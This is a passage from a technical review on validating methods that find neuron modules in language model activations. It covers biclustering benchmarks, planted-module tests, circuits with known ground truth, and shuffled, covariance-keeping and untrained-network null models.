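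Padilha and Campello then made the task harder in five ways, and tested each algorithm only on patterns that it could recover.

| What they varied | Range | Algorithms that did well throughout (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Added noise with standard deviation 0 to 1 | 6 |
| Number of blocks | 1 to 5 | 9 |
| Equal overlap | Two blocks that share 0 to 30 rows and as many columns | 3 |
| Unequal overlap | Two blocks that share more rows than columns, or the reverse | 3 |
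| Block size | 25 × 25 to 75 × 75 | 7 |

No algorithm did well on all five, and overlapping blocks caused the most trouble. The COALESCE algorithm usually merged two overlapping blocks into one. In a language model, this error would make two modules look like a single broad one. Cheng and Church's algorithm replaces each block it finds with random numbers before searching for the next, which damages any other block that shares some of those cells.

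Even these results probably overstate how well the algorithms work, because the tests used information that nobody who studies a language model has. Algorithms that need the number of blocks as an input received the true number. Bimax and BiBit also received the true numbers of rows and columns, and they were two of the three algorithms that coped with equal overlap and two of the three that coped with unequal overlap. Where an algorithm had several possible settings, the researchers chose the ones that worked best on the hardest datasets.

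The benchmark also shows that scoring can make a successful algorithm appear to fail. An earlier comparison of 12 algorithms concluded that none could separate heavily overlapping blocks. Padilha and Campello found three that could, including two from the earlier comparison. They used better scores and relaxed a rule for removing near-duplicates. The old rule discarded any block that shared more than 25 percent of its cells with blocks already selected. At the highest level of overlap, the planted blocks shared 36 percent, so the rule would have discarded a correct block.

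Two of the 17 algorithms put every row and every column in a block, so they would have scored lower on the basic matrices for the same reason as in the last row of the toy example. Padilha and Campello therefore tested them on separate matrices with ten groups of rows and five groups of columns, which make a checkerboard of 50 blocks. Each algorithm did best on the pattern it was designed for, and both still performed well with noise. This ranks the two fairly, but it leaves out the case that matters most for a language model, where many neurons may belong to no module. A method like Yu and colleagues' should be tested on both kinds of matrix.

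The same two algorithms were generally the best at grouping tumour samples by type in 35 real cancer datasets. Each sample has exactly one type, which suits a method that puts every sample in exactly one group. Most of the other algorithms left many samples ungrouped.

### Forty-two methods on known gene regulation

Real modules may not resemble any that a researcher would think to plant in test data. Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, therefore used modules that biologists had already established. They took records of which regulators (proteins that switch genes on or off) control which genes, and treated genes that share a regulator as a known module. They also tried two other definitions, one requiring genes to have exactly the same regulators.

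They ran 42 methods on nine datasets: two from the bacterium *E. coli*, two from yeast, three from humans and two from simulated gene networks. The methods included 22 for ordinary clustering and nine for biclustering. They chose each method's settings on one dataset and tested it on another, to avoid tuning it to the data they would score it on.

Raw scores depend on the size and number of the modules, so Saelens and colleagues compared each score with chance. They shuffled the names of the genes in the known modules, which keeps the number, sizes and overlaps of the modules but makes their membership random. They did this 500 times and divided the method's score by its average score on the shuffled versions. If a method had a recovery of 0.12 on the known modules and an average of 0.04 on the shuffled ones, its normalised recovery would be 3. A value of 1 means the method did no better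 than chance. The final result combined recovery, relevance and two related scores.

The best methods were variants of independent component analysis, which Liu and colleagues applied to GPT-2. Biclustering had no clear advantage over ordinary clustering, and most biclustering methods that look for complex patterns did little better than chance, or worse. Independent component analysis did worse than clustering when there were few samples, but that is less of a problem for language models, because new inputs are easy to get.

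Biclustering has done better in other comparisons. Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues (2014), in *Biclustering Methods*, compared 13 biclustering and two clustering methods on two human datasets and recommended biclustering methods such as Plaid and SAMBA for well-defined samples. Saelens and colleagues attribute such disagreements mainly to the choice of settings, reliance on synthetic data and too few scores. But Oghabian and colleagues used real data, and part of the difference may come from what each study scored. One of Oghabian and colleagues' scores measured how well the blocks separated types of tissue, whereas Saelens and colleagues scored only the genes in a block and ignored its samples. A neuron-and-input co-cluster groups both neurons and inputs, so a test should score both.

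On the human datasets, however, all the methods generally performed at or below chance. Saelens and colleagues blamed the reference list, which they believe contains many false links between regulators and genes. For the human data, they switched to a score that measures whether the genes under each regulator are concentrated in at least one module. Their explanation is plausible, since many of the same methods beat chance on bacteria, yeast and simulated data, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the method or the list is at fault.

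Lists of known modules can also be incomplete. Slightly more than half of the genes were in no known module, and most of these probably belong to modules that biologists haven't discovered yet. Saelens and colleagues therefore removed these genes from the found modules before scoring. The same precaution makes sense for neurons, since researchers know the functions of very few of them.

### Planting modules in real activations

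A researcher can plant modules in a language model's activation matrix as follows:

1. Record the activations for a large set of real prompts. Choose some neurons and some prompts at random.
2. Raise each chosen neuron's activation on each chosen prompt by *d* times that neuron's standard deviation.
3. Standardise the matrix again and run the method with exactly the settings planned for the real analysis. Don't supply the size or number of the planted modules.
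4. Calculate the recovery of the planted modules, then repeat with other random choices.
5. Plot recovery against strength (*d*), size and overlap. Include *d* = 0, where any recovery is due to chance.

Real activations are a better background than random numbers because they are correlated across neurons and may include occasional extreme values. But any blocks the method finds besides the planted modules may also be real modules, so low relevance is not evidence of an error. To measure relevance, the researcher has to plant the same modules in a background without modules, such as shuffled activations.

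The strengths should match what the method reports on real data. If the planted module contains a share *p* of the prompts, step 2 raises each neuron's mean by *pd* and multiplies its variance by about 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². After standardisation, the block mean is therefore about

block mean = *d*(1 − *p*) / √(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²)

With a tenth of the prompts in the module, a *d* of 0.8 gives a block mean of 0.70, the value Yu and colleagues reported for ten modules. The upregulated blocks in Padilha and Campello's basic matrices correspond to a *d* of 5, which would give a block mean of 2.5. Even at their highest noise level, those blocks are about 3.5 standard deviations above the background. An algorithm that finds such blocks could easily miss modules as weak as those researchers report in language models, so the plot needs to include values of *d* below 1.

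A planted module can be too small to recover at any strength. Yu and colleagues' ten modules had about 53,000 neurons each. If someone planted a module of 500 neurons and the method put all 500 in the same module, the Jaccard index between the planted and recovered sets of neurons would still be below 0.01. Failing to find small modules with this setting is therefore not evidence that the model has none.

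Step 2 raises the activity of all the chosen neurons on all the chosen prompts, which is the pattern that a method that looks for blocks with a high mean should find. Most of the algorithms in Padilha and Campello's test recovered only one pattern out of six, so good recovery of uniform blocks is weak evidence that a method would find other patterns. The researcher should also plant modules in which each neuron responds to only some of the prompts, or in which some neurons become less active while others become more active.

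### Networks with a known circuit

Changing numbers in a matrix tests whether a method finds patterns of activity, but not whether those patterns correspond to how a network computes. To test this correspondence, researchers can build a network whose inner workings they know. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each has a known circuit, meaning the set of parts that carry out its task.

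Gupta and colleagues based 85 of the networks on Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Tracr's networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to run the same programs, with the program's variables assigned to particular parts of each network. During training, they ran a network on two inputs and copied the activations of one part from the second run into the first. The output had to change just as the program's output does when the corresponding variable changes, or stay the same if the part had no assigned role. They trained the 16 main networks until both conditions held in every validation case.

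They then used those 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

Some of that gap may come from how the networks were trained. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large models. But a method could also fail because of a quirk in these networks that large models lack.

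The benchmark cannot yet score neuron-and-input co-clusters. Its known parts are attention heads and whole MLP layers, not individual neurons. Each network also performs only one task, so there are no groups of inputs to match with groups of neurons. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks with finer parts and several circuits each. A test might use a layer of 100 neurons, with 20 assigned to each of three tasks and 40 to none. A researcher could co-cluster the layer's activations on a mixture of inputs from the three tasks, then calculate recovery and relevance, because training would determine which neurons have a role.

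### Neurons that interventions have identified

The most realistic test uses an ordinary language model in which researchers have already established the role of certain neurons by changing them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 such neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses them to add numbers and to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. It calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

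To find the neurons, Feucht and colleagues first searched the model's internal state for a small set of directions that carry the answer. Copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another changes the model's answer in the way addition predicts. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output weights point mostly in those directions, which gave 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Switching off these 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. Most of the errors in the second test involved two large numbers, so they think the list lacks some neurons that handle large sums.

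Shilov and colleagues used this list to check the attribution scores from which they later built their neuron groups. They ran 256 prompts for each of four tasks, ranked the neurons in layer 18 by average score, and counted how many known neurons were in the top 40.

| Task | Known neurons | In the top 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
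| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

This is far better than chance, since 40 random neurons from the layer would contain an average of 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons. The differences between tasks are harder to interpret. A high share is easier to reach for weekdays simply because the top 40 has to include only 15 known neurons, rather than 28. The other 26 neurons in the weekday top 40 could be errors, or they could be weekday neurons missing from the list of known ones.

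Using only prompts about the task in question also made the check much easier, because Shilov and colleagues did not yet have to separate arithmetic from anything else. They tested the ranking of individual neurons, not the groups. The result also does not carry over to co-clustering, which usually starts from activations.

A comparable test for co-clustering would run the method on Llama-3.1-8B with arithmetic questions among many other prompts, then check which modules contain the 28 neurons. With ten large modules, the Jaccard index would be close to zero even if all 28 were in the same module, so it is more useful to count how many share one. If the modules were equal in size and each neuron were assigned to one at random, ten or more of the 28 would share a module only about once in 400 times. Neurons from the same layer may tend to share a module anyway, so the researcher should also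 compare the 28 with random groups of 28 neurons from layer 18.

Even a good method might separate some neurons that belong to the same known module. Feucht and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to sums of an even and an odd number, and another that responds only to sums of two even numbers. Without both neurons, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. If every column of the activation matrix is a single sum, the two neurons respond to different columns and don't form a block. If the columns also include poems and news articles, both may look like arithmetic neurons and end up in the same module. So a method could recover every uniform block that a researcher plants and still split this pair.

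## Comparing the modules with shuffled and simulated activations

A method that recovers planted modules can also return modules from data that have none, as Yu and colleagues' search always does. Researchers can run the same search on null data, made by shuffling the real activations or simulating new ones, and check whether the modules from the language model are stronger than those from the null data.

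### How to run the comparison

1. Choose a statistic before seeing the results, such as the block mean of the whole partition.
2. Make a null matrix of the same size, which keeps certain properties of the real matrix but has no modules.
3. Run the complete analysis on the null matrix, from standardisation to the final partition, and record the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new null matrices, *B* in all.
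5. Count the null runs whose statistic is at least as high as the real one (*b*), and calculate the p-value:

p = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

If the real matrix had no more structure than the null matrices, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 results, so the formula counts it as one of them. If two of 99 null runs match or exceed the real block mean, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The lowest possible value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 null runs, and 0.001 requires at least 999.

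The easiest mistake is to skip the search in step 3. If a researcher shuffles the matrix but keeps the original groups, the block mean falls to about zero, because nobody has searched the shuffled matrix for better groups. Almost any block found by a search would have a higher mean than that. The null runs must include every step that could have raised the real statistic. If the researcher kept the best of 20 random starts, each null run must do the same.

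### What each null model keeps

The more a null model keeps of the real data, the fewer other explanations remain when the real modules beat it.

| Null model | What it keeps | What could explain a stronger real result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Each neuron's mean and standard deviation | Extreme values, or any relation between neurons |
| Shuffling within each neuron | Also each neuron's exact set of values | Any relation between neurons |
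| Keeping row and column totals | Also how much each prompt raises or lowers activity overall | Relations beyond a general rise or fall |
| Keeping the covariance | How strongly each pair of neurons varies together | Separate groups, or another departure from smooth variation |

To shuffle within neurons, a researcher randomly reorders each neuron's values across the prompts, using a different order for every neuron. This also removes each prompt's overall effect, which matters if some prompts raise the activity of nearly all neurons, because a search for single strong blocks will then pick those prompts with almost any set of neurons. To keep the prompt effect, the researcher can subtract each prompt's average from its column, shuffle the remainders within each neuron, and add the averages back. Row totals then stay exactly the same, and column totals stay nearly the same if there are many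 neurons.

The covariance of two standardised neurons is simply their correlation. Yu and colleagues' largest matrix has about 141 billion pairs of neurons, but a null model can keep all their correlations without calculating any. The researcher multiplies the standardised matrix A by a random rotation Q, so that every null prompt is a mixture of all the real prompts:

null matrix = AQ, and (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

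The rotation doesn't change the correlations between neurons, which depend only on AAᵀ, provided that it leaves each neuron's mean at zero. But the mixing makes each neuron's values close to normally distributed, which removes the extreme values that shuffling within neurons keeps. Real modules should therefore beat both null models.

Shuffling also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the values would be equally likely if the null hypothesis were true. Roach and Valdar (2018) explain this requirement of ordinary permutation tests in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, and suspect that the tests' intuitive appeal has led people to use them where other methods would be more appropriate. Activations are not exchangeable if, for example, neurons respond differently to English and Chinese prompts. A full shuffle removes that difference along with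 any modules, so the real data can score higher than the shuffled data because of language alone.

Roach and Valdar weight each reordering by its probability under the null hypothesis. That requires a probability model of the data, which nobody has for a language model's activations. A simpler option is to shuffle only among prompts that are exchangeable, such as those of similar length in the same language.

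### Large modules in pure noise

An illustrative calculation shows how little it takes to beat independent noise. Suppose that a matrix contains only independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its 7,000 prompts form ten equal groups. A neuron's average over 700 prompts then has a standard deviation of 1/√700, or 0.038. Each neuron joins the group where its average is highest, and the highest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The block mean is therefore about

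1.54 / √700 = 0.058

The search also moves prompts between groups, but with as many neurons as in Yu and colleagues' largest matrix, this cannot raise the block mean above about 0.07. The same calculation works for other numbers of modules:

| Modules | Block mean in noise | Block mean that Yu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.445 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.702 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.870 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.008 |

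The reported values are 10 to 14 times higher than those from noise, which is good evidence that the neurons' activations are related. But some relation is expected in any trained network, and almost any real data would give higher values than this null. With half a million neurons, the noise value would also vary by less than 0.0001 from run to run, so a real block mean just 0.001 higher would be statistically significant. For large matrices, researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

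Shuffling within neurons gives almost the same result, because an average of 700 values is close to normally distributed whatever the values are. Even a neuron that is active on only one of the 7,000 prompts would average only 0.11 in its best group of 700 prompts. It would average 8.4 in its best group of ten, so extreme values affect small modules much more.

The noise calculation can also identify neurons that don't belong in their module, which is useful when a method assigns every neuron to a module. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* (Chung, 2020) tests the membership of individual cells in this way, instead of testing only whole clusters. In the example with ten groups, 95 percent of pure-noise neurons would have an average below 0.10 in their best group. To have at most a 5 percent chance of accepting any noise neuron among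 530,432, a researcher would need to raise the threshold to about 0.21.

### Small blocks in pure noise

A search can find much stronger blocks in noise if it is free to choose small ones. Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues (2009), in *Finding large average submatrices in high dimensional data*, developed a biclustering method, LAS, whose score takes this into account. For a block of *k* rows and *l* columns with mean τ, in a matrix of *m* rows and *n* columns, the score is

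score = −ln [ C(*m*, *k*) × C(*n*, *l*) × Φ(−τ√(*kl*)) ]

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rows from *m*, and C(*n*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* columns from *n*. Φ(−τ√(*kl*)) is the probability that *kl* independent standard normal numbers have an average of at least τ. The product in brackets is therefore an upper limit on the probability that noise contains any block of that size with a mean of at least τ. This is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. A block is significant at 5 percent if its score is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

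In a matrix of 1,000 neurons and 200 inputs, a block of 20 neurons and 10 inputs chosen in advance would be significant with a mean of 1.645/√200, or 0.12. But the matrix has about 8 × 10⁵⁷ blocks of this size, so a block found by searching needs a mean of about 1.15, nearly ten times as high, to be significant after correction for the search.

| Block | Mean needed if chosen in advance | Mean needed after a search |
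|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons × 10 inputs | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 200 neurons × 50 inputs | 0.02 | 0.35 |

A block mean of 0.70 would therefore be strong evidence against noise for the larger block and none at all for the smaller one.

Mathematical work suggests that this correction is about right, at least for small blocks, even though many of the possible blocks overlap and so don't provide separate chances. Bhamidi, Dey and Nobel (2012), in *Energy Landscape for large average submatrix detection problems in Gaussian random matrices*, analysed the strongest blocks in a square matrix of noise. *Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix* (2016) summarises their result as showing that the highest mean of any *k* × *k* block in an *n* × *n* matrix is about 2√(ln *n* / *k*) when *n* is very large compared with *k*. The simple correction gives the same formula in that case. *RDT based upper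 bounds on the largest average submatrix values* (2026) studies blocks that take up a fixed share of the rows and columns, which are closer to the modules that Yu and colleagues' method returns.

No search can check all these blocks. LAS alternates between choosing the best rows for the current columns and the best columns for the current rows, and stops when neither step improves the block. Bhamidi and colleagues showed that the number of blocks where such a search can stop grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*, even in a matrix of pure noise. LAS therefore starts 1,000 times for each block it returns and keeps the best result.

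*On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices* (2010) used the same kind of search on simulated noise and found blocks of about the size that theory predicts. A less thorough search would find weaker blocks in noise, so the formula's threshold would be too high for that search. Rerunning the search on null data gives a fairer comparison.

The score also assumes normally distributed values, so a few extreme values can make a very small block look highly significant. Shabalin and colleagues found many such values in both of their cancer datasets, and compressed them by replacing the size of each value, |x|, with ln(1 + |x|).

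The other limit is that the score treats the matrix's values as independent. In 117 breast cancer samples with 13,666 genes, the best LAS block scored 12,883, against a threshold of 3. Separate k-means clustering of the genes and the samples also produced a block scoring 6,316. Scores this high probably reflect how strongly genes are correlated more than they reflect particular blocks. If the 20 neurons in the example had an average correlation of 0.2 with each other, the standard deviation of chance averages for a block chosen in advance would be 2.2 times what the formula assumes.

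When Shabalin and colleagues compared their blocks with known groups of genes, they required a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ because the standard test for such overlaps gives p-values that are too low when genes are even moderately correlated. The LAS score is still useful for ranking blocks of different sizes, which is one of the purposes they give for it, but a high score isn't enough to show that a block is a real module.

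LAS also searches only for blocks with a high mean. *BSig*, a toolbox for testing biclusters, also covers other patterns, such as rows that differ by a fixed amount or factor, and rows that rank the columns in the same order. A test needs to match the pattern the search targeted, because some patterns arise by chance far more easily than others.

### Testing ten modules at once

A partition of ten modules can beat a null model because two of them are strong, even if the other eight are no better than noise. Researchers should therefore test each module as well as the whole partition. But if they test ten modules that are all noise at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent.

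The solution is to record only the strongest module from each null run and compare every real module with those strongest modules. If the strongest null module reaches a block mean of 0.12 or more in four of 99 runs, a real module with a block mean of 0.12 has a corrected p-value of (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If the whole matrix were null, there would be at most a 5 percent chance that any of the ten modules would pass at this level.

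This works best when the modules are similar in size. Otherwise the strongest null module is usually small, and a large real module has to exceed a value that no large module could reach by chance. Replacing the block mean with a score that accounts for size, such as the LAS score, largely solves this. The p-values still come from the null runs, so the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

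### Smooth variation that looks like modules

The most misleading data for these tests have strong correlations but no separate groups. Suppose that prompts differ only in how technical they are, and that this follows a bell curve, with most prompts near the middle. Half of the neurons become more active as prompts get more technical, and the other half become less active:

activation = ±0.7 × technicality + noise

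Technicality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there is just enough noise to give each neuron a standard deviation of 1. A search for two modules will match the first half of the neurons with the prompts of above-average technicality, and the second half with the rest. A normally distributed quantity lies on average 0.798 standard deviations from its mean, so the block mean is

0.7 × 0.798 = 0.56

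The heat map will show 0.56 in both diagonal cells and −0.56 in the other two. Most prompts are near the boundary and nothing separates the two groups, yet the map looks like clear evidence of two modules. The neurons in this example come in two kinds, but the pattern doesn't depend on that. If their weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the block mean would only fall to 0.40.

With 7,000 prompts, the same search would give approximately these results:

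| Data | Block mean |
|---|---|
| One smooth factor (the example) | 0.56 |
| Independent noise | 0.01 |
| Example shuffled within each neuron | 0.01 |
| Example with row and column totals kept | 0.01 |
| Example with covariance kept | 0.56 |
| Two separate groups of prompts with the same covariance | 0.70 |

The example's block mean is more than 50 times that of the first three null models. Keeping the column totals doesn't help a null model match the example, because the rises in one half of the neurons cancel the falls in the other. Only the null model that keeps the covariance gives the same block mean as the example, so a block mean this high doesn't require separate groups.

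In the last row, technicality is either −1 or +1. The correlations between neurons are the same as in the example, but the block mean is 0.70, so separate groups can produce a higher block mean than this null model.

A block mean above 0.56 does not prove that the prompts form separate groups. If technicality were spread evenly over a range instead of following a bell curve, the block mean would be 0.61. A histogram of the prompts' scores on the factor would help, because two separate groups would produce two peaks.

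*Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* describes real neurons of this kind. The researchers sorted the neurons into response types using their scores on a few main patterns of activity. They reported that each set of scores had a single peak and no obvious clusters, so they had to design a rule for drawing the boundaries. Such categories can still be useful for describing cells.

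### Covariance-keeping nulls in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who record many neurons at once often use a null model of this kind, developed by Elsayed and Cunningham. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that researchers can find many kinds of pattern by chance in a large and complex enough dataset. The method therefore creates artificial recordings with the same averages and correlations as the real ones across time, neurons and experimental conditions. A pattern counts as new only if it is stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial ones.

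*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three null models, ordered from loosest to strictest. All three keep the averages. The first also keeps the covariance across time, the second adds the covariance across neurons, and the third adds the covariance across sounds. If an effect is stronger in the real data than under the first model but not the second, adding the covariance across neurons is enough to explain it. Researchers can use the null models for activation matrices in the same way and report the block mean under each one.

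Matrix size also affects the result. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* examined whether the joint activity of many neurons rotates over time, as if circling a point. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial datasets to test whether the rotation was just a by-product of how individual neurons behave. The rotation was significant in the full recordings, but not when they kept only as many neurons as they had muscle signals. Similarly, a module that is significant against the null in a model with 500,000 neurons may not be in a smaller model simply because there are fewer neurons, so comparisons between models should use the same number of neurons.

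### Shuffling labels instead of activations

Researchers searching for a difference between two labelled groups can shuffle the labels without changing any correlation in the data. *Heterogeneity analysis provides evidence for a genetically homogeneous subtype of bipolar-disorder* (McGrouther, Rangan and colleagues, 2024) searched for biclusters of patients and genetic variants in 2,524 people with bipolar disorder and 4,106 without it. Its algorithm repeatedly removes the patients and variants that contribute least to the difference between the two groups. If some patients share a distinctive genetic pattern, they should remain until late in the process.

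The researchers randomly swapped the labels "patient" and "control" 128 times, only between people of similar ancestry, and reran the whole search each time. Variants that people tend to inherit together were still correlated in the shuffled data, so those correlations alone could not make the real result stand out. The p-value was about 1/64 or lower, close to the minimum of 1/129 for 128 runs. It covered all stages of the search, so the researchers didn't benefit from picking the best stage. They later found the pattern in three further datasets.

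The bicluster had no clear boundary. The difference was about equally significant whether the bicluster included 47 percent of the patients or 21 percent, and the researchers concluded that there was a core of similar patients, surrounded by others who resembled them less and less. A null model can therefore support the existence of a pattern without showing where its boundary is.

A researcher could search a language model for neurons that distinguish some programming prompts from other prompts, and then swap the labels among prompts of similar length and language. For the modules from Yu and colleagues' search, swapping labels would test only whether the modules are related to the categories. It wouldn't test whether they are real structure, because the search doesn't use category labels and would return the same modules after any swap.

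### Testing the number of modules

Null models can also help to choose the number of modules. Watanabe and Suzuki (2021), in *A Goodness-of-fit Test on the Number of Biclusters in a Relational Data*, propose a test that starts from zero biclusters and adds one at a time:

1. Find the best set of biclusters of the current number.
2. Subtract from each value the mean of its bicluster and divide by the bicluster's standard deviation. Do the same for the background, which is everything outside the biclusters.
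3. Measure the strongest pattern that remains, using the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, where Z is the matrix of remainders.
4. If that pattern is stronger than noise would produce, add a bicluster and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Unlike Yu and colleagues' method, this one can return zero biclusters, and it allows a neuron to belong to several. But it assumes that the values inside a bicluster vary independently around a common mean, and that the search finds exactly the right biclusters if the matrix is large enough. Watanabe and Suzuki say that no known algorithm guarantees the second assumption when rows or columns can belong to several biclusters, so they used an approximate one in their experiments.

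The independence assumption is a serious problem for neurons. In the technicality example, dividing the prompts at the average leaves 36 percent of the variation in technicality inside the two halves, so the neurons are still correlated within each half. With enough data, the test would reject two modules, then three, and keep dividing the continuum into smaller pieces. The final number of modules would depend mostly on how many neurons and prompts the researcher used.

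Biologists have the same problem when they sort cells into types by gene activity. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025) points out that most popular clustering tools don't test their results statistically, which can lead to too many or too few clusters. Researchers often divide cells into clusters and then use the same data to test which genes differ between them. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues explain in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* that this practice, called double dipping, can make an unnecessary split look real. If the algorithm has divided a single cell type in two, the tests will still find differences, because the algorithm divided the cells according to those differences. Their method corrects for this with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the real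 ones but have no real differences between clusters.

### Whether a strict null erases real modules

A serious objection to null models that keep the covariance is that they can make a test miss real modules. If a programming module is a set of neurons that become more active the more code a prompt contains, the correlations between those neurons are the main sign of the module in the data. A null model that keeps these correlations also keeps the module, so the search finds it in the null data too, and the module does not look unusual.

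This is true of modules whose activity varies smoothly, but not of modules with clearly separate groups of prompts. Suppose a matrix has ten equal modules with a block mean of 0.70, and that apart from noise each neuron is equally active on all of its module's prompts and equally inactive on all others. Neurons in the same module then have an average correlation of only about 0.05. A normally distributed null with the same correlations gives a block mean of about 0.38, well below the real modules' 0.70.

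If the activity of the ten groups of neurons varied smoothly instead, the average correlation within a group would have to be about 0.19 to give a block mean of 0.70, and the null would also give 0.70. So a block mean of 0.70 is compatible with both separate modules and smooth variation. The correlations inside the modules would help show which is more likely, but Yu and colleagues don't report them.

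For smoothly varying modules, the conclusion should depend on which null models the result beats. If it beats shuffling within neurons but not the covariance-keeping null, the neurons do vary together, but the result does not justify dividing the prompts into separate groups or claiming that the model has ten distinct modules with the boundaries the search drew. The neurons could still perform a common function, which a researcher could test by switching them off.

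Strict tests can also miss groups that are clearly separate. SigClust, a widely used test for clusters, uses a single normal distribution with the data's covariance as its null. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (Keefe, 2023) shows that SigClust often fails to detect clusters of very different sizes, as when one is a rare subtype of a disease, and proposes a more sensitive version. A language model could well have modules that only a few prompts activate, and these would be hard to detect for the same reason.

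Utro (2011), in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, gives an example with real data, leukaemia samples from three known classes. Utro used the gap statistic, which chooses a number of clusters by comparing how compact they are with what would be expected in null data. The null scattered points evenly along the main directions in which the data vary. With one hierarchical clustering algorithm, the first peak was at one cluster, which would mean that the data had no separate groups, and the next was at four. The algorithm, rather than the null, may have caused this error. Planting modules of known size and strength in the data and running the same test would show which modules it can detect.

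A compromise is to keep only the correlations that have a known, uninteresting cause. A researcher can predict each neuron's activation from the prompt's length and language, shuffle the residuals across prompts separately for each neuron, and add the prediction back. This null keeps any blocks that length and language produce but removes other relations between neurons, including those due to smoothly varying modules. If the modules found in the real activations score higher than those found in the null, they need another explanation, which could still be a confound the researcher left out.

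## Comparing the modules with untrained and altered networks

Modules can pass a comparison with shuffled activations even if training did not produce them. Shuffling rearranges the trained model's activations, so the comparison can show that neurons respond in a coordinated way, but not why. Even a null that preserves covariance keeps the trained model's correlations, whatever their cause.

Activations are somewhat coordinated even in an untrained network. Two requests for Python functions share many tokens, and a network with random weights still turns a given token into the same vector each time. Its first layer therefore receives similar input from both requests, and its neurons respond to them similarly. A sonnet contains other tokens and gets a different response. Shuffling removes this similarity, so an untrained network would look highly structured compared with its own shuffled activations.

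An illustrative calculation suggests the effect could be large. Suppose the prompts form ten equal groups, all equally different from each other, and every neuron is a random weighted sum of its layer's inputs. If group membership explains a share *s* of the variation in those inputs, a search for ten modules gives a block mean of about 1.6√*s*. A share of 5 percent gives 0.36, and a share of 19 percent gives 0.70, the value Yu and colleagues reported. They did not test an untrained network, so we don't know how much of the 0.70 an untrained Qwen2.5 would reach.

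### Which networks to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends analysing altered versions of a network with the same method as the original. Different alterations answer different questions:

| Null network | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, tokenizer and prompts | Did learning matter? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
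| One layer reinitialised | All the other trained layers | Which layers carry the module? |
| Rotated activations | Everything a layer's activations contain about the text | Are single neurons the right units? |
| Early checkpoint | The same network with less training | When did the module appear? |
| Network trained on other data | Architecture and amount of training | Did the content of the training data matter? |

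There are several ways to randomize weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained token embeddings and draws the weight matrices inside the layers from a normal distribution. A widely used software library sets the standard deviation to 0.02 by default, but the paper varies it because the scale of the weights can affect the results. Another option is to give each random matrix the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces. Researchers should report which method they used.

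Reinitialising one layer leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so the neurons in that layer receive the same input as before but have random weights. If they form as strong a programming module as the trained neurons did, their input already separated programming from other prompts. Later layers are harder to interpret because they receive input unlike anything they received in training.

A rotation leaves the network alone and replaces the neurons of a layer with random mixtures of them. If X holds the layer's activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and R is a random rotation, the new activations are RX. The rotation in the covariance-keeping null mixed prompts and preserved the correlations between neurons. This one mixes neurons and preserves the distances between tokens:

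(RX)ᵀ(RX) = XᵀRᵀRX = XᵀX

Suppose one neuron has activation 8 on a programming token and 1 on a poetry token, and a second neuron has the reverse. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one unit with activation 6.4 on both tokens and another with 4.9 on the programming token and −4.9 on the poetry token. After the analysis takes absolute values, neither unit distinguishes programming from poetry.

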